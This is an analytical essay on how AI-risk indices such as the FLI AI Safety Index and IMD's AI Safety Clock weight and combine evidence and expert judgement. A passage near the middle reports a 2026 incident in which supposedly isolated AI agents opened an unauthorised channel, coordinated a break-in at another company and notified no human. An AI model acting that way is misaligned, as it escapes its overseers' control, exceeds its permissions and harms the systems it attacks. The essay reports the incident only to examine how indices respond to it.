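The Future of Life Institute publishes more about its method than IMD or the Bulletin, so an outsider can examine its weights in some detail. The July 2026 edition of its index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, grouped into six domains. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, safety tests and news reports. They also sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine returned.

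Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence. Each gave every company a single letter grade per domain, rather than a score for each indicator, and graded only the domains within their expertise. The Future of Life Institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so reviewers could emphasise those they thought most critical. It then converted the letters to points on the scale that American universities use (A is 4.0, A− is 3.7, B+ is 3.3, down to 0.7 for D− and 0 for F), averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and averaged the six domain scores.

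The table shows the July 2026 grades. The last column is a recalculation, the plain average of the six letters after conversion to points.

| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Published score | Average of letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 | 2.55 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− | 2.28 | 2.10 |
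| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− | 2.01 | 1.95 |
| Meta | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| Z.ai | F | C− | D− | F | F | D | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| xAI | D− | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F | F | D− | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D− | 0.33 | 0.12 |

When domains have equal weights but different numbers of indicators, the indicators have unequal weights. Existential Safety, which covers plans for controlling systems at least as capable as humans, has four indicators, while Information Sharing has ten. If reviewers weight the indicators equally within each domain, a company's strategy for preventing catastrophe counts for about 4.2% of the overall score (a quarter of a sixth), and its signature on the European Union's code of practice counts for about 1.7%. Reviewers choose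 their own emphasis, so the real weights could be quite different.

The reviewers' comments suggest that the same indicator can have different weights for different companies. The institute added military use of AI as an indicator in this edition, and its report describes defence work by several of the companies, but the reviewers explicitly weighed military use only in Anthropic's case. A fixed formula would prevent this, but it would also stop a reviewer from giving extra weight to an unusually serious incident.

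The choice of indicators reflects values as well as evidence. One of the ten indicators under Information Sharing is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company could test its systems carefully and still disagree with that policy.

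Mistral, the French company that came last, told Axios that the approach penalises open models, which anyone can download and modify (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). It has a point about at least one indicator, which rewards companies for stopping users from removing a model's safeguards through further training. A company that gives its models away can hardly prevent this. Whether it should lose points for that depends on whether one sees openness as a danger or, as Mistral does, as a check on the power of a few companies. However, Mistral received an F in five domains, which a single indicator can't explain.

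The domains' effective weights also differ from their equal stated weights. Calculated from the letter grades, Governance accounts for about 20% of the variance in the nine companies' averages and Existential Safety for about 11%. (Each share is the domain's covariance with the average, divided by six times the average's variance.) Six companies got an F for Existential Safety and none got above a D+, so the domain lowers every company's average but does little to separate the companies. It is also the domain closest to the risks the two clocks are meant to track.

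The domains also overlap. Across the nine companies, the letter grades for Risk Assessment and Information Sharing have a correlation of 0.94. This may be because careful companies also tend to be open. But the institute concedes that it relies mainly on public information and has difficulty distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice. A company that tests its models thoroughly but publishes nothing would lose points under Information Sharing and probably again under Risk Assessment.

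### Recomputing a published score

In the first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), Anthropic received C+, B−, D+, D+, C+ and D+, and an overall score of 2.13. Converting the letters gives:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 1.3 + 2.3 + 1.3) ÷ 6 = 1.87

The two-page summary of that edition does not state how the institute reached 2.13. The 2026 report suggests rounding as a simpler explanation than unequal domain weights. In that report, each domain score is the average of several reviewers' grades, and the overall score is the average of the domain scores. The published letters are rounded from the domain scores, so averaging the letters may not give the overall score.

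The institute seems to round scores down when it assigns letter grades. In July 2026 Anthropic's 2.66 earned a C+, although it is much closer to the 2.7 of a B−. In 2024 Meta's 0.65 earned an F, although a D− is 0.7. If the institute also rounds domain scores down, a C+ covers anything from 2.3 to just under 2.7. With equally weighted domains, Anthropic's six domain grades from 2024 are then consistent with an overall score from 1.87 to just under 2.25, a range that includes the published 2.13. Rounding to the nearest grade would not explain that score, because the highest it permits with equal weights is about 2.06.

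The same check works for the other companies in three of the index's four editions: 2024, July 2026 and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). All 23 company scores in these editions are within the range that rounding down would allow. All are also above the average of the letter grades, which would be very unlikely if the institute rounded to the nearest grade. The methodology section of the 2026 report gives no rounding rule, so rounding down remains an inference. The ranges are also too wide for the check to detect slightly unequal domain weights in 2024.

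The institute may not have applied the rule consistently. The July 2026 table gives OpenAI a C for its score of 2.28, but the text of the same report gives it a C+, which starts at 2.3.

The index has a published aggregation rule, but it is not fully a formula index, because the institute keeps the individual grades confidential and only it can apply the rule exactly. An outsider can only narrow Anthropic's 2024 score to a range about 0.4 points wide, which includes both C− and C scores.

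### Ravallion's objection to composites

Some critics object to combining indicators at all when there is no good basis for the weights. A consumer price index has such a basis, because it weights hundreds of prices by what households spend. In *Mashup Indices of Development* (2012), Ravallion used the term "mashup index" for a composite whose makers choose the indicators, the scaling, the weights and the rule for combining them with little guidance from theory or established practice. The results can depend heavily on those choices. He found that the meaning of such indices was often unclear, and doubted that they added much to a dashboard that shows the components separately.

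Every index of AI risk or AI safety fits Ravallion's description. No theory determines how many points of whistleblower protection are worth one point of testing for dangerous capabilities. On his view, IMD would do better to publish separate readings for sophistication, autonomy and execution, and readers of the AI Safety Index should look at the six domain grades and ignore the overall one.

A dashboard, however, leaves the weighting to its readers. To choose between two companies, or decide whether the world has become more dangerous, they must still judge how much each indicator matters relative to the others. They can at least use their own values, but they probably won't write the weights down either.

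The OECD and European Commission handbook, which predates Ravallion's paper, accepts that the choices are partly arbitrary and recommends that makers use two tests to show how much they affect the index. In an uncertainty analysis, the makers recalculate the index many times with different defensible weights, scalings and rules, and report how far the results spread. In a sensitivity analysis, they identify which choices caused most of the spread. A country that ranks between third and fifth in nearly every version has a fairly secure position.

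This addresses the complaint that rankings are fragile, since readers can see which ones are, but it doesn't address Ravallion's complaint about meaning. Even if a company came first under every set of weights, readers could not learn from the tests what its score measures or whether the index's makers picked the right indicators. The results also depend on which alternatives the makers tried.

### Testing other weights on the AI Safety Index

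The methodology section of the July 2026 report includes no such test, but the published letter grades are enough for a rough one. The table shows each company's score under five rules. "Half on" a domain means that domain counts for 50% of the score and the other five count for 10% each.

| Rule | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Alibaba Cloud | Z.ai | xAI | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
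| Equal domains | 2.55 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.05 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Domains weighted by number of indicators | 2.68 | 2.19 | 2.10 | 1.06 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Half on Existential Safety | 2.05 | 1.78 | 1.57 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Half on Current Harms | 2.61 | 2.06 | 1.97 | 0.91 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Geometric mean | 2.45 | 2.05 | 1.87 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

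No choice of weights could put any of the other six companies above Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, because each of these three has a higher letter grade than all six in every domain. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is almost as hard to reverse. According to the institute, OpenAI does better only in Risk Assessment. Both companies have a C+ there, so the difference is less than 0.4 points. Even with the largest possible difference, Risk Assessment would need about 57% of the total weight to put OpenAI first, if the other domains shared the rest equally.

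Further down the ranking, the order depends more on the weights. Meta has a D− for Current Harms, while Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each have a C−. Alibaba Cloud overtakes Meta once that domain's weight exceeds about 39%. That is a high weight, but not an absurd one for someone who cares mainly about people AI is already hurting. Z.ai's published lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud is too small to mean anything, and the letter grades alone reverse their order.

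The grades are less stable than the ranking. When Existential Safety gets half the weight and scores are calculated from the letter grades, Anthropic drops from a C+ to a C and Meta from a D to an F, but every company keeps its place. Under the geometric mean, an F in a single domain brings the whole score to zero. This is partly because an F counts as zero even when the underlying average is as high as 0.7, but it also shows how much companies in the middle of the table rely on high grades in some domains to offset low grades in others.

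Changes of rank between editions can also depend on the weights. The institute highlighted that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between December 2025 and July 2026, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. But in December only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth, and xAI ranked fourth largely because of a C for Information Sharing. Someone who thought the other domains already penalised secrecy might leave that domain out. Based on the letter grades, Meta would then have ranked fourth in both editions and xAI seventh in both, tied with DeepSeek in December.

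## Formula against judgement

Those recalculations were possible because the Future of Life Institute publishes its grades and averages them by a known rule. Nobody can recalculate the AI Safety Clock or the Doomsday Clock, because their makers settle each reading by discussion. The case for replacing that discussion with a formula has two premises. The first is that mechanical rules have usually matched or beaten expert judgement in studies comparing the two. The second is that setting a risk index is the same kind of task as the tasks in those studies. If both are true, IMD and the Bulletin should each adopt a rule and set their clocks by it.

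### The record of formulas against experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl began this line of research in 1954 with his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared two ways of predicting how a person would fare from the same information, such as test scores and grades. Grove and Meehl's later paper, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, defines the clinical method as one in which someone considers the information informally, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the conclusion. By Grove and Meehl's definition, the Bulletin's board uses the clinical method.

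Meehl's evidence favoured the equations, and later evidence has too. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, the mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate than the human judges. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the judges were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In many studies the two did about equally well, but a formula is usually cheaper to run than a panel, which is a reason to prefer it when they tie.

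The psychologist Robyn Dawes offered an explanation in his 1979 paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. He argued that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. He cited a study in which expert doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. The doctors coded several features of each sample and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the features they had coded did predict survival.

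### Why equal weights do well

Dawes also found that the weights in a formula matter less than one might expect. He tried to predict how highly the faculty at the University of Oregon would rate 111 psychology students a few years after admission. His formula combined an entrance test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college. He set the weights in two ways, by regression (a statistical method that finds the best-fitting weights in a sample) and by counting all three inputs equally.

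| Method | Correlation with later faculty ratings |
|---|---|
| Admissions committee's own ratings | 0.19 |
| Formula with weights from regression | 0.38 |
| Formula with equal weights | 0.48 |

The committee's figure is the least reliable, because it rests on only 23 of the students. The committee had also rejected the applicants it thought weakest, which tends to lower the correlation among those it admitted. Equal weights did better than fitted ones, which is more surprising. Regression weights partly reflect accidents of the sample, so they do worse on new cases. Dawes reports that regression weights need at least 15 or 20 cases per indicator before they predict better than equal weights.

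A short calculation shows why the loss from equal weights is usually small. Suppose the best possible formula gives three indicators weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but someone who doesn't know this counts them equally. If the indicators are uncorrelated and vary equally, the correlation between the two totals is:

(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) ÷ √(3 × (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²)) = 0.94

If each pair of indicators has a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the totals rises to 0.98. But suppose the third indicator lowers the outcome, so that its correct weight is −0.2, and the equal-weight formula still adds it. With uncorrelated indicators, the correlation between the totals then drops from 0.94 to 0.56. Giving one minor indicator the wrong sign lowers the correlation far more here than getting the sizes of all the weights wrong.

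Dawes's results therefore depend on indicators for which a higher score means a higher outcome, whatever the other scores are. In one example, he and a colleague predicted the happiness of 42 couples by subtracting how often they argued from how often they made love, two indicators whose directions were obvious. Only two of the 30 happy couples argued more often than they made love, compared with all 12 of the unhappy couples.

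### Without an outcome

Each of these studies had an outcome that researchers could compare with the predictions, such as faculty ratings or survival times. With a record of outcomes, researchers can tell which indicators are worth including, whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, and whether the formula or the expert did better. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, so the weak premise is that setting a risk index is the same kind of task.

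People disagree about whether a rise in several plausible indicators means more risk or less. A rise in reported AI incidents could mean that systems have become more dangerous or that companies have become more honest. IMD counts the spread of open models as a danger, while Mistral sees them as a check on the power of a few companies. fasterplease complains that the Bulletin treats AI mainly as a multiplier of threats and gives little credit to its uses in balancing power grids or designing batteries. On that view, some advances in AI should move the Doomsday Clock backwards.

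Dawes favoured a formula even when the outcome can't be measured. A university, for example, might want to admit students who will eventually achieve "professional self-actualization", which nobody can define precisely and which would take at least 20 years to observe. He argued that the university still has a good idea of what such success depends on, and that the alternative is to combine the same information by intuition. This is sensible for students, because test scores and grades have predicted related outcomes that have been measured. A formula for AI risk has no comparable support. Researchers can count smaller harms, such as intrusions by AI agents, but they don't know whether the things that predict those harms also predict a catastrophe.

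The research gives IMD and the Bulletin reason to suspect that they combine evidence poorly, but no formula that anyone could show to be more accurate.

### What a formula still provides

A formula has other advantages that don't depend on accuracy. Outsiders can recompute the figure and catch mistakes. The same inputs always give the same figure, whereas a panel might choose a different one if it met on another day or just after an alarming news story. And when people disagree with the result, they can see exactly where they disagree.

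Suppose one assessor scores AI at 8 for sophistication, 6 for autonomy and 3 for execution, and averages the scores to get 5.7. A second assessor gets 6.3 because she scores execution at 5. A third accepts all of the first assessor's scores but gives execution half of the total weight, and gets 5.0. The first two disagree about what AI systems can do in the physical world, which evidence might settle, while the first and third disagree about how much that ability matters. Readers who saw only the three totals could not tell these disagreements apart.

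Denver used this separation in the 1970s to choose a bullet for its police, a case Dawes discusses at length. The police wanted a bullet that would stop an attacker more reliably, critics feared that it would cause worse injuries, and both sides had been arguing about particular bullets. Researchers asked ballistics experts to rate the candidates for stopping power, severity of injury and danger to bystanders, and asked the city's politicians and residents how much each of these mattered. A formula with equal weights then combined the ratings, and the city adopted a bullet selected this way. No outcome could have proved the weights right, but the experts judged only the ballistics and left the question of values to the politicians and residents.

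Without a formula, arguments about an index often turn into arguments about its makers. Rühle (2017), in *The Trouble with Doomsday*, doubts that physicists or Nobel laureates in biology are authorities on nuclear deterrence. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Doomsday Clock Is Wrong* (2020), a commentary from a conservative American think tank, objects to the Bulletin's politics. Gizmodo's *For the Love of God, Stop Making Inscrutable Doomsday Clocks* points out that Wade's professorship at IMD depends on money from TONOMUS, a subsidiary of the Saudi development project NEOM. Each complaint might be fair, but none would show whether a particular reading is too high. Critics of a formula could also attack its makers, but they could name the input they think is wrong as well.

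### The broken leg

Meehl, who did much to promote formulas, also gave the best-known example of when to overrule one. In his example, a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Anyone with common sense who learns that the professor has just broken his leg will ignore that prediction. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that none occurred in the data used to build it.

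The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a broken leg of this kind. Someone designing a formula two years earlier might have included test scores, chip sales and new laws, but probably not AI agents setting up their own communication channel and using it to organise a break-in. Such a formula would have given the same figure before and after the attack, whereas a panel could take the attack into account as soon as it heard of it. This advantage is larger for AI than for university admissions, because AI changes faster than anyone could revise a list of indicators.

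Experts tend to find too many exceptions like the broken leg. Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that, for this reason, clinicians who were free to overrule a formula generally did worse than the formula alone. A broken leg is also unusually easy to interpret, because everybody knows how it affects walking. But specialists can disagree about whether an AI incident revealed a new danger or only a badly secured test.

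The makers of an index could limit this problem by publishing both the formula's figure and their final one, with a reason for any difference. Readers could then see whether, for example, every adjustment over five years had raised the stated risk, although nobody could check whether the adjustments made the index more accurate.

### Arguing with written reasons

An index set by judgement can also be challenged if its makers explain their reasoning. The Bulletin's statements are long enough for critics to dispute point by point. The Heritage Foundation commentary argues that the January 2020 statement left out Russia's new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, while blaming the United States for the decline of arms control. A reader can look up the statement and decide whether the omission matters.

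The same commentary accuses the Bulletin of inconsistency for leaving the hand alone in 2016, when North Korea tested two nuclear weapons. This charge is weaker than it looks, because the board sets the clock in January. It could not respond to the second test, in September, until January 2017, when it moved the hand forward by half a minute. Rühle also says the Bulletin turned the clock back by several minutes merely because it expected Barack Obama to do great things for disarmament. The board moved the hand back only one minute in January 2010, from five minutes to midnight to six, but his main point stands if it was rewarding promises.

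Critics can have these arguments only because the Bulletin gave reasons. But they cannot dispute the step from those reasons to the number, so even a critic who won every point would not know what the reading should have been. If the board was wrong to blame the United States over Iran, perhaps it should have set the hand five seconds further back, or thirty, or left it where it was.

### Doing Business

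Publishing a formula also lets those being scored target what it measures. The standard example is the World Bank's Doing Business index, which ranked up to 190 economies by how easy their rules made it for local firms to do business. Its method was public and used figures such as the number of days needed to register a company. Governments took the ranking seriously. In 2012 Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, ordered his government to raise the country from 120th place to 20th by 2018. A government with such a goal can speed up the procedures that the index measures and neglect the rest.

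The World Bank discontinued its Doing Business index in September 2021 because of cheating inside the Bank. WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank hired to investigate, reported that year that staff had altered China's data in the 2018 edition under pressure from senior officials. China ranked 85th in the draft and 78th in the published report. The Bank had already found irregularities in the 2020 edition affecting Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan.

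Doing Business also shows how a formula can hide choices. In the 2010s Chile's rank rose and fell under different governments, largely because the Bank kept revising its method. In 2018 Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa, economists at the Center for Global Development, recalculated the scores with a constant method and found that most of the change disappeared. An outside review for the Bank found no sign of deliberate manipulation in Chile's case, but the revisions still misled readers who trusted the ranking because it came from a formula.

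Critics of formulas take all this as a point for judgement. I think it is a weaker point than it seems.

The investigators could identify which of China's figures had changed and how each change affected its rank. If an index were set by discussion, officials who wanted a better reading would only have to persuade the people setting it, and they might leave no trace. The Bank's successor project, Business Ready, keeps formulas but publishes the detailed data behind its scores.

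The risk of gaming also depends on what an index rates. An AI company can raise its grade on the AI Safety Index by answering the institute's survey, even though this makes no model safer. A single company could do little to change the result of a formula that rates the state of AI worldwide. The makers of such an index have the most influence over its figure, as the World Bank did over its own, and publishing the inputs helps prevent them from manipulating it.

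### Inferring a panel's rule from its past readings

A possible compromise is to let experts judge a series of cases, work out statistically what weights they seem to be using, and then apply those weights as a formula. Dawes recounts that Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, used this idea in 1923 to analyse "what is on the corn judge's mind".

Formulas of this kind often predict better than the people they imitate. In one study, University of Illinois students predicted other students' grades from ten measures of background, aptitude and personality. A model of each judge's own weights was more accurate than the judge in every case. In another study, the models were more accurate than 26 of 29 clinical psychologists at telling neurosis from psychosis. The usual explanation is that a model applies a judge's general policy without the day-to-day inconsistency.

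Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 bank loan officers tried to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, against 72% for the models that imitated them. When another researcher rescaled the financial ratios, some of which had very lopsided distributions, the result reversed, and 72% of the models beat the officers they imitated.

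For IMD's clock, the simplest version of the formula would be:

minutes to midnight = a + b₁ × sophistication + b₂ × autonomy + b₃ × execution

The formula has four unknown numbers, and IMD has published five readings. Four readings would be enough to fix the unknowns, which leaves only one (one degree of freedom) to test whether the formula fits. With so few readings, almost any inputs will seem to fit. If an outsider filled in the three dimensions with random numbers, the fitted formula would explain 75% of the variance in the readings on average, and more than 90% of it about two times in five.

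There is a further obstacle, because IMD has not published scores for the dimensions. The scores in this table are invented.

| Date | Sophistication | Autonomy | Execution | Actual reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 29 |
| December 2024 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 26 |
| February 2025 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 24 |
| September 2025 | 7.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 20 |
| March 2026 | 8.2 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 18 |

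Three formulas give exactly the five published readings when rounded to whole minutes, because the three scores rise together. Each starts at 29 minutes and subtracts a fixed amount for each point that one score has risen since the launch, ignoring the other two. The amount is 5 minutes for sophistication, 3.1 for autonomy and 4 for execution.

The formulas predict different future readings. If execution rose by one point and nothing else changed, the formulas based on sophistication and autonomy would leave the hand at 18, while the one based on execution would move it to 14. We can't tell from the past readings which formula is closest to IMD's thinking.

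More readings would help. Dawes's ratio of 15 to 20 cases per indicator, which is only a rough guide here, implies 45 to 60 readings for three indicators. IMD would need another 15 to 20 years to produce them at the pace of its clock's first 18 months. The Doomsday Clock has a much longer history, but different people have set it and the list of threats has grown. Keith Payne, an American nuclear strategist whom Rühle quotes, thought that only nuclear testing and formal arms control seemed to affect its movements. His informal attempt to infer the rule describes, at best, the years before the Bulletin added other threats.

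IMD could get a better answer in an afternoon by asking its assessors to set the clock for 60 imaginary situations with different combinations of scores. The results would show how much weight the assessors give each dimension and whether they treat a low score for execution as a limit on the danger, but not whether they are right. The Illinois models predicted actual grades better than their judges did, but a model of IMD's panel could be shown only to be more consistent than the panel.

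### IMD's signals and the events of July 2026

Even without a formula, readers can check a panel for consistency by comparing its later decisions with what it said would matter. In March 2026, for example, IMD wrote that the next move would probably depend less on another powerful model than on whether AI crossed "certain thresholds", and it named several developments to watch.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents came four months later. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on it in August 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Tang (2026) adds in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*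 that none of the agents tried to notify a human.

| Development IMD named in March 2026 | Events of summer 2026 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous agents operating continuously across organisations with minimal human oversight | Agents from one company broke into another's systems without instructions to do so | Partial; the attack lasted days and was not a continuous operation |
| Frontier models coordinating with other AI systems | Hundreds of agents shared messages and files and took part in the attack | Close, though the agents came from one developer |
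| Longer-term strategic planning by frontier models | The agents pursued an attack over several days | Unclear; IMD gave no length of time |
| A growing role for AI in critical infrastructure and military decisions | Security breaches in Australia's public healthcare system | Unclear; a breach is not the same as a role in running the system |

El Cronista's *UN*, an agency report on a conference in New York, is the source for the Australian breaches. Experts at the conference cited them and the Hugging Face attack as evidence of an ongoing loss of control. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports that Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of a United Nations scientific panel, said of the same attack that three conditions for losing control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that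 allowed it.

By early September, IMD had still not moved the clock's hand. It did not have to wait for a regular review, since it says it also updates the clock "as developments necessitate". In February 2025 it moved the hand within weeks of the Chinese company DeepSeek releasing a powerful model. The July attack was much closer than that release to the thresholds IMD had named.

This does not prove that IMD was inconsistent. IMD said only that the next move would "likely" depend on such thresholds, and its team could reasonably have concluded that the attack exposed poor security at one company rather than a change in what AI can do. If so, IMD needed only to publish a dated note, "reviewed in August, no change", with that reason. Readers could then have checked whether IMD applied the same reasoning to the next incident.

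IMD could make a threshold easier to apply by stating a specific condition, as the UN panel does in its definition of loss of control. Hindustan Times reports that the panel means a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. People would still disagree about what counts as "reliably", but they would be judging the same stated condition. IMD could also announce in advance how many minutes it would assign to each condition.

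### Structured judgement

A panel can adopt much of the discipline of a formula without giving up its discretion. The best-known procedure for this is the Delphi method, developed in the 1950s by researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Experts answer the same questions separately and anonymously. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts may then revise their answers. After two or more rounds, the coordinator reports the final answers, usually as a median with a measure of their spread.

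Anonymity keeps a senior or forceful member from dominating, and the separate first round records what each person thought before hearing from the others. Gene Rowe and George Wright, in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), reviewed studies that compared Delphi groups with groups that simply talked. The Delphi groups were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and about equal in two. Like the research on formulas, those comparisons needed questions with checkable answers.

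Each assessor for the AI Safety Clock could score the three dimensions and propose a reading, with reasons, before seeing anyone else's. IMD could publish the scores from every round, under code numbers if the assessors preferred. The assessors could still adjust for an unforeseen event such as the July attack, and so move the hand, but readers would see how many of them had adjusted and by how much.

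Such records would also make the panel's implicit rule easier to find. If ten assessors had each proposed a reading and scored sophistication, autonomy and execution at all five settings since September 2024, there would now be 50 readings to analyse instead of five. These would provide less information than 50 separate cases, because the assessors would have seen the same evidence at each setting, but they could show whether the assessors who rated execution highest also wanted the hand closest to midnight.

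## Combining experts: equal weights, earned weights and what an average hides

If IMD's assessors each proposed a separate reading, the team would still need a rule for combining them into one. IMD argues that combined assessments are more accurate, and that combining them is less risky than trusting a single method when nobody knows which method is best. A short proof supports a version of both claims, but also shows that combining assessments guarantees little.

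### Why an average beats a typical expert

Suppose several experts estimate a quantity whose true value is t. One of them answers x, and m is the mean of all the answers. That expert's error splits into two parts, the distance from the answer to the mean and the distance from the mean to the truth:

x − t = (x − m) + (m − t)

Squaring both sides gives:

(x − t)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

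Now average this over all the experts. The middle term disappears, because the differences between the answers and their own mean add up to zero. The average of (x − m)² is the variance of the answers, so:

(m − t)² = average of (x − t)² − variance of the answers

A variance can't be negative, so the squared error of the experts' mean estimate is never larger than the average of their individual squared errors, and it is smaller whenever they disagree. The social scientist Scott Page, who popularised this result in *The Difference* (2007), calls it the diversity prediction theorem.

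Suppose three experts predict that an AI system will score 40, 50 and 90 on a test, and it scores 70. Their squared errors are 900, 400 and 400, which average 567, and the variance of their predictions is 467. Their mean prediction is 60, which has a squared error of 100, equal to the average squared error minus the variance.

The proof does not assume that the experts are independent, or even competent, but it compares the mean with the average expert, not the best one. If the predictions had been 40, 50 and 60 and the system had scored 90, the mean would have been further off than the expert who predicted 60. Its squared error would have been 1,600, only slightly below the experts' average of 1,667, because all three predictions were too low and their errors could not cancel.

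The proof also applies only when there is a true value. An AI system has a real test score, but nobody has defined a correct reading of the AI Safety Clock, so IMD cannot claim that averaging brings its readings closer to a correct one.

### Errors that experts share

How much a panel gains from averaging depends on how closely its members' errors are related. If n experts have errors of the same typical size, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the panel is worth this many independent experts:

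n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 20 experts and a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, this is 20 ÷ 10.5, or about 1.9. Adding more experts of the same kind hardly helps, because the figure can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is 2 here.

| Experts on the panel | Worth, if ρ = 0 | Worth, if ρ = 0.1 | Worth, if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Two experts with unrelated errors are as good as a thousand whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. In 1985, the decision researchers Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler worked out how correlated errors limit the value of adding experts.

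People who assess AI risk can easily make the same mistakes, because they read the same papers, use the same models and talk to one another. If IMD's assessors all rely on its dashboard, they share the gaps created by whatever it leaves out. Anonymous first rounds stop panel members from copying each other, but their judgements can still rest on the same sources.

Measuring this correlation requires knowing the right answers, because two experts who agree may both be right or both be wrong for the same reason. Those answers aren't available for AI catastrophe, so nobody can say whether a panel of 20 experts provides as much information as two independent opinions or as ten.

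### Five answers and four rules

The choice of aggregation rule matters most when the experts' answers are far apart. Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The table shows four ways of combining these estimates, and how each result changes if one expert gives a more extreme estimate.

| Rule | Combined answer | If 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | If 50% becomes 90% |
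|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.2% | 15.2% | 23.2% |
| Mean without the highest and lowest answers | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.0% | 1.0% | 6.1% |

The last rule converts each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability.

The mean depends heavily on the most worried expert, whose estimate accounts for 50 of the 76.1 percentage points being averaged. The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive to the least worried expert. An expert who moves from one in a thousand to one in a million cuts the combined answer by three quarters, and one who answers zero makes it zero.

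The mean suits someone who thinks one of the five estimates is right but has no idea which. It is also the figure to use for expected losses, because a one-in-five chance that the risk is 50% adds ten percentage points to the overall risk.

The forecasting researcher Jaime Sevilla argued for the geometric mean of odds in a 2021 essay. One advantage is that it treats new evidence consistently. If all five experts learn something that triples the odds of a catastrophe, the geometric mean gives the same result whether you update each expert's answer or the combined one. The ordinary mean gives 26.9% if you update the individual answers and 35.0% if you update the average.

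The median protects a panel's combined figure against a careless or attention-seeking answer, but it ignores how far the answers on either side are from it. None of these arguments is enough to establish that one rule is right for every purpose, so a combined figure is hard to interpret unless its makers say which rule they used.

Some forecasters extremise the combined probability, which means pushing it away from 50%. Jonathan Baron and colleagues explained one reason in a 2014 paper. If five people each say 70% on the basis of different evidence, someone who had all that evidence would be more confident than any of them. A common method is to raise the odds to a power. With a power of 2, 70% becomes 84%.

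The same step would turn the 4.0% in the table into 0.18%. Researchers choose the power by testing which value would have worked best on past questions, but there are no past AI extinctions to test it on. If the experts are all using the same evidence, there may be no reason to extremise.

### Weights earned on test questions

All of these rules treat the experts alike. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, proposed weighting them by their performance instead. He called his method the classical model and set it out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Analysts have since used it to help assess nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions.

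Alongside the questions that matter, each expert answers about ten seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If the expert is well calibrated, then over many questions 5% of the true answers should fall below the lowest value, 45% in each of the two middle bands, and 5% above the highest value.

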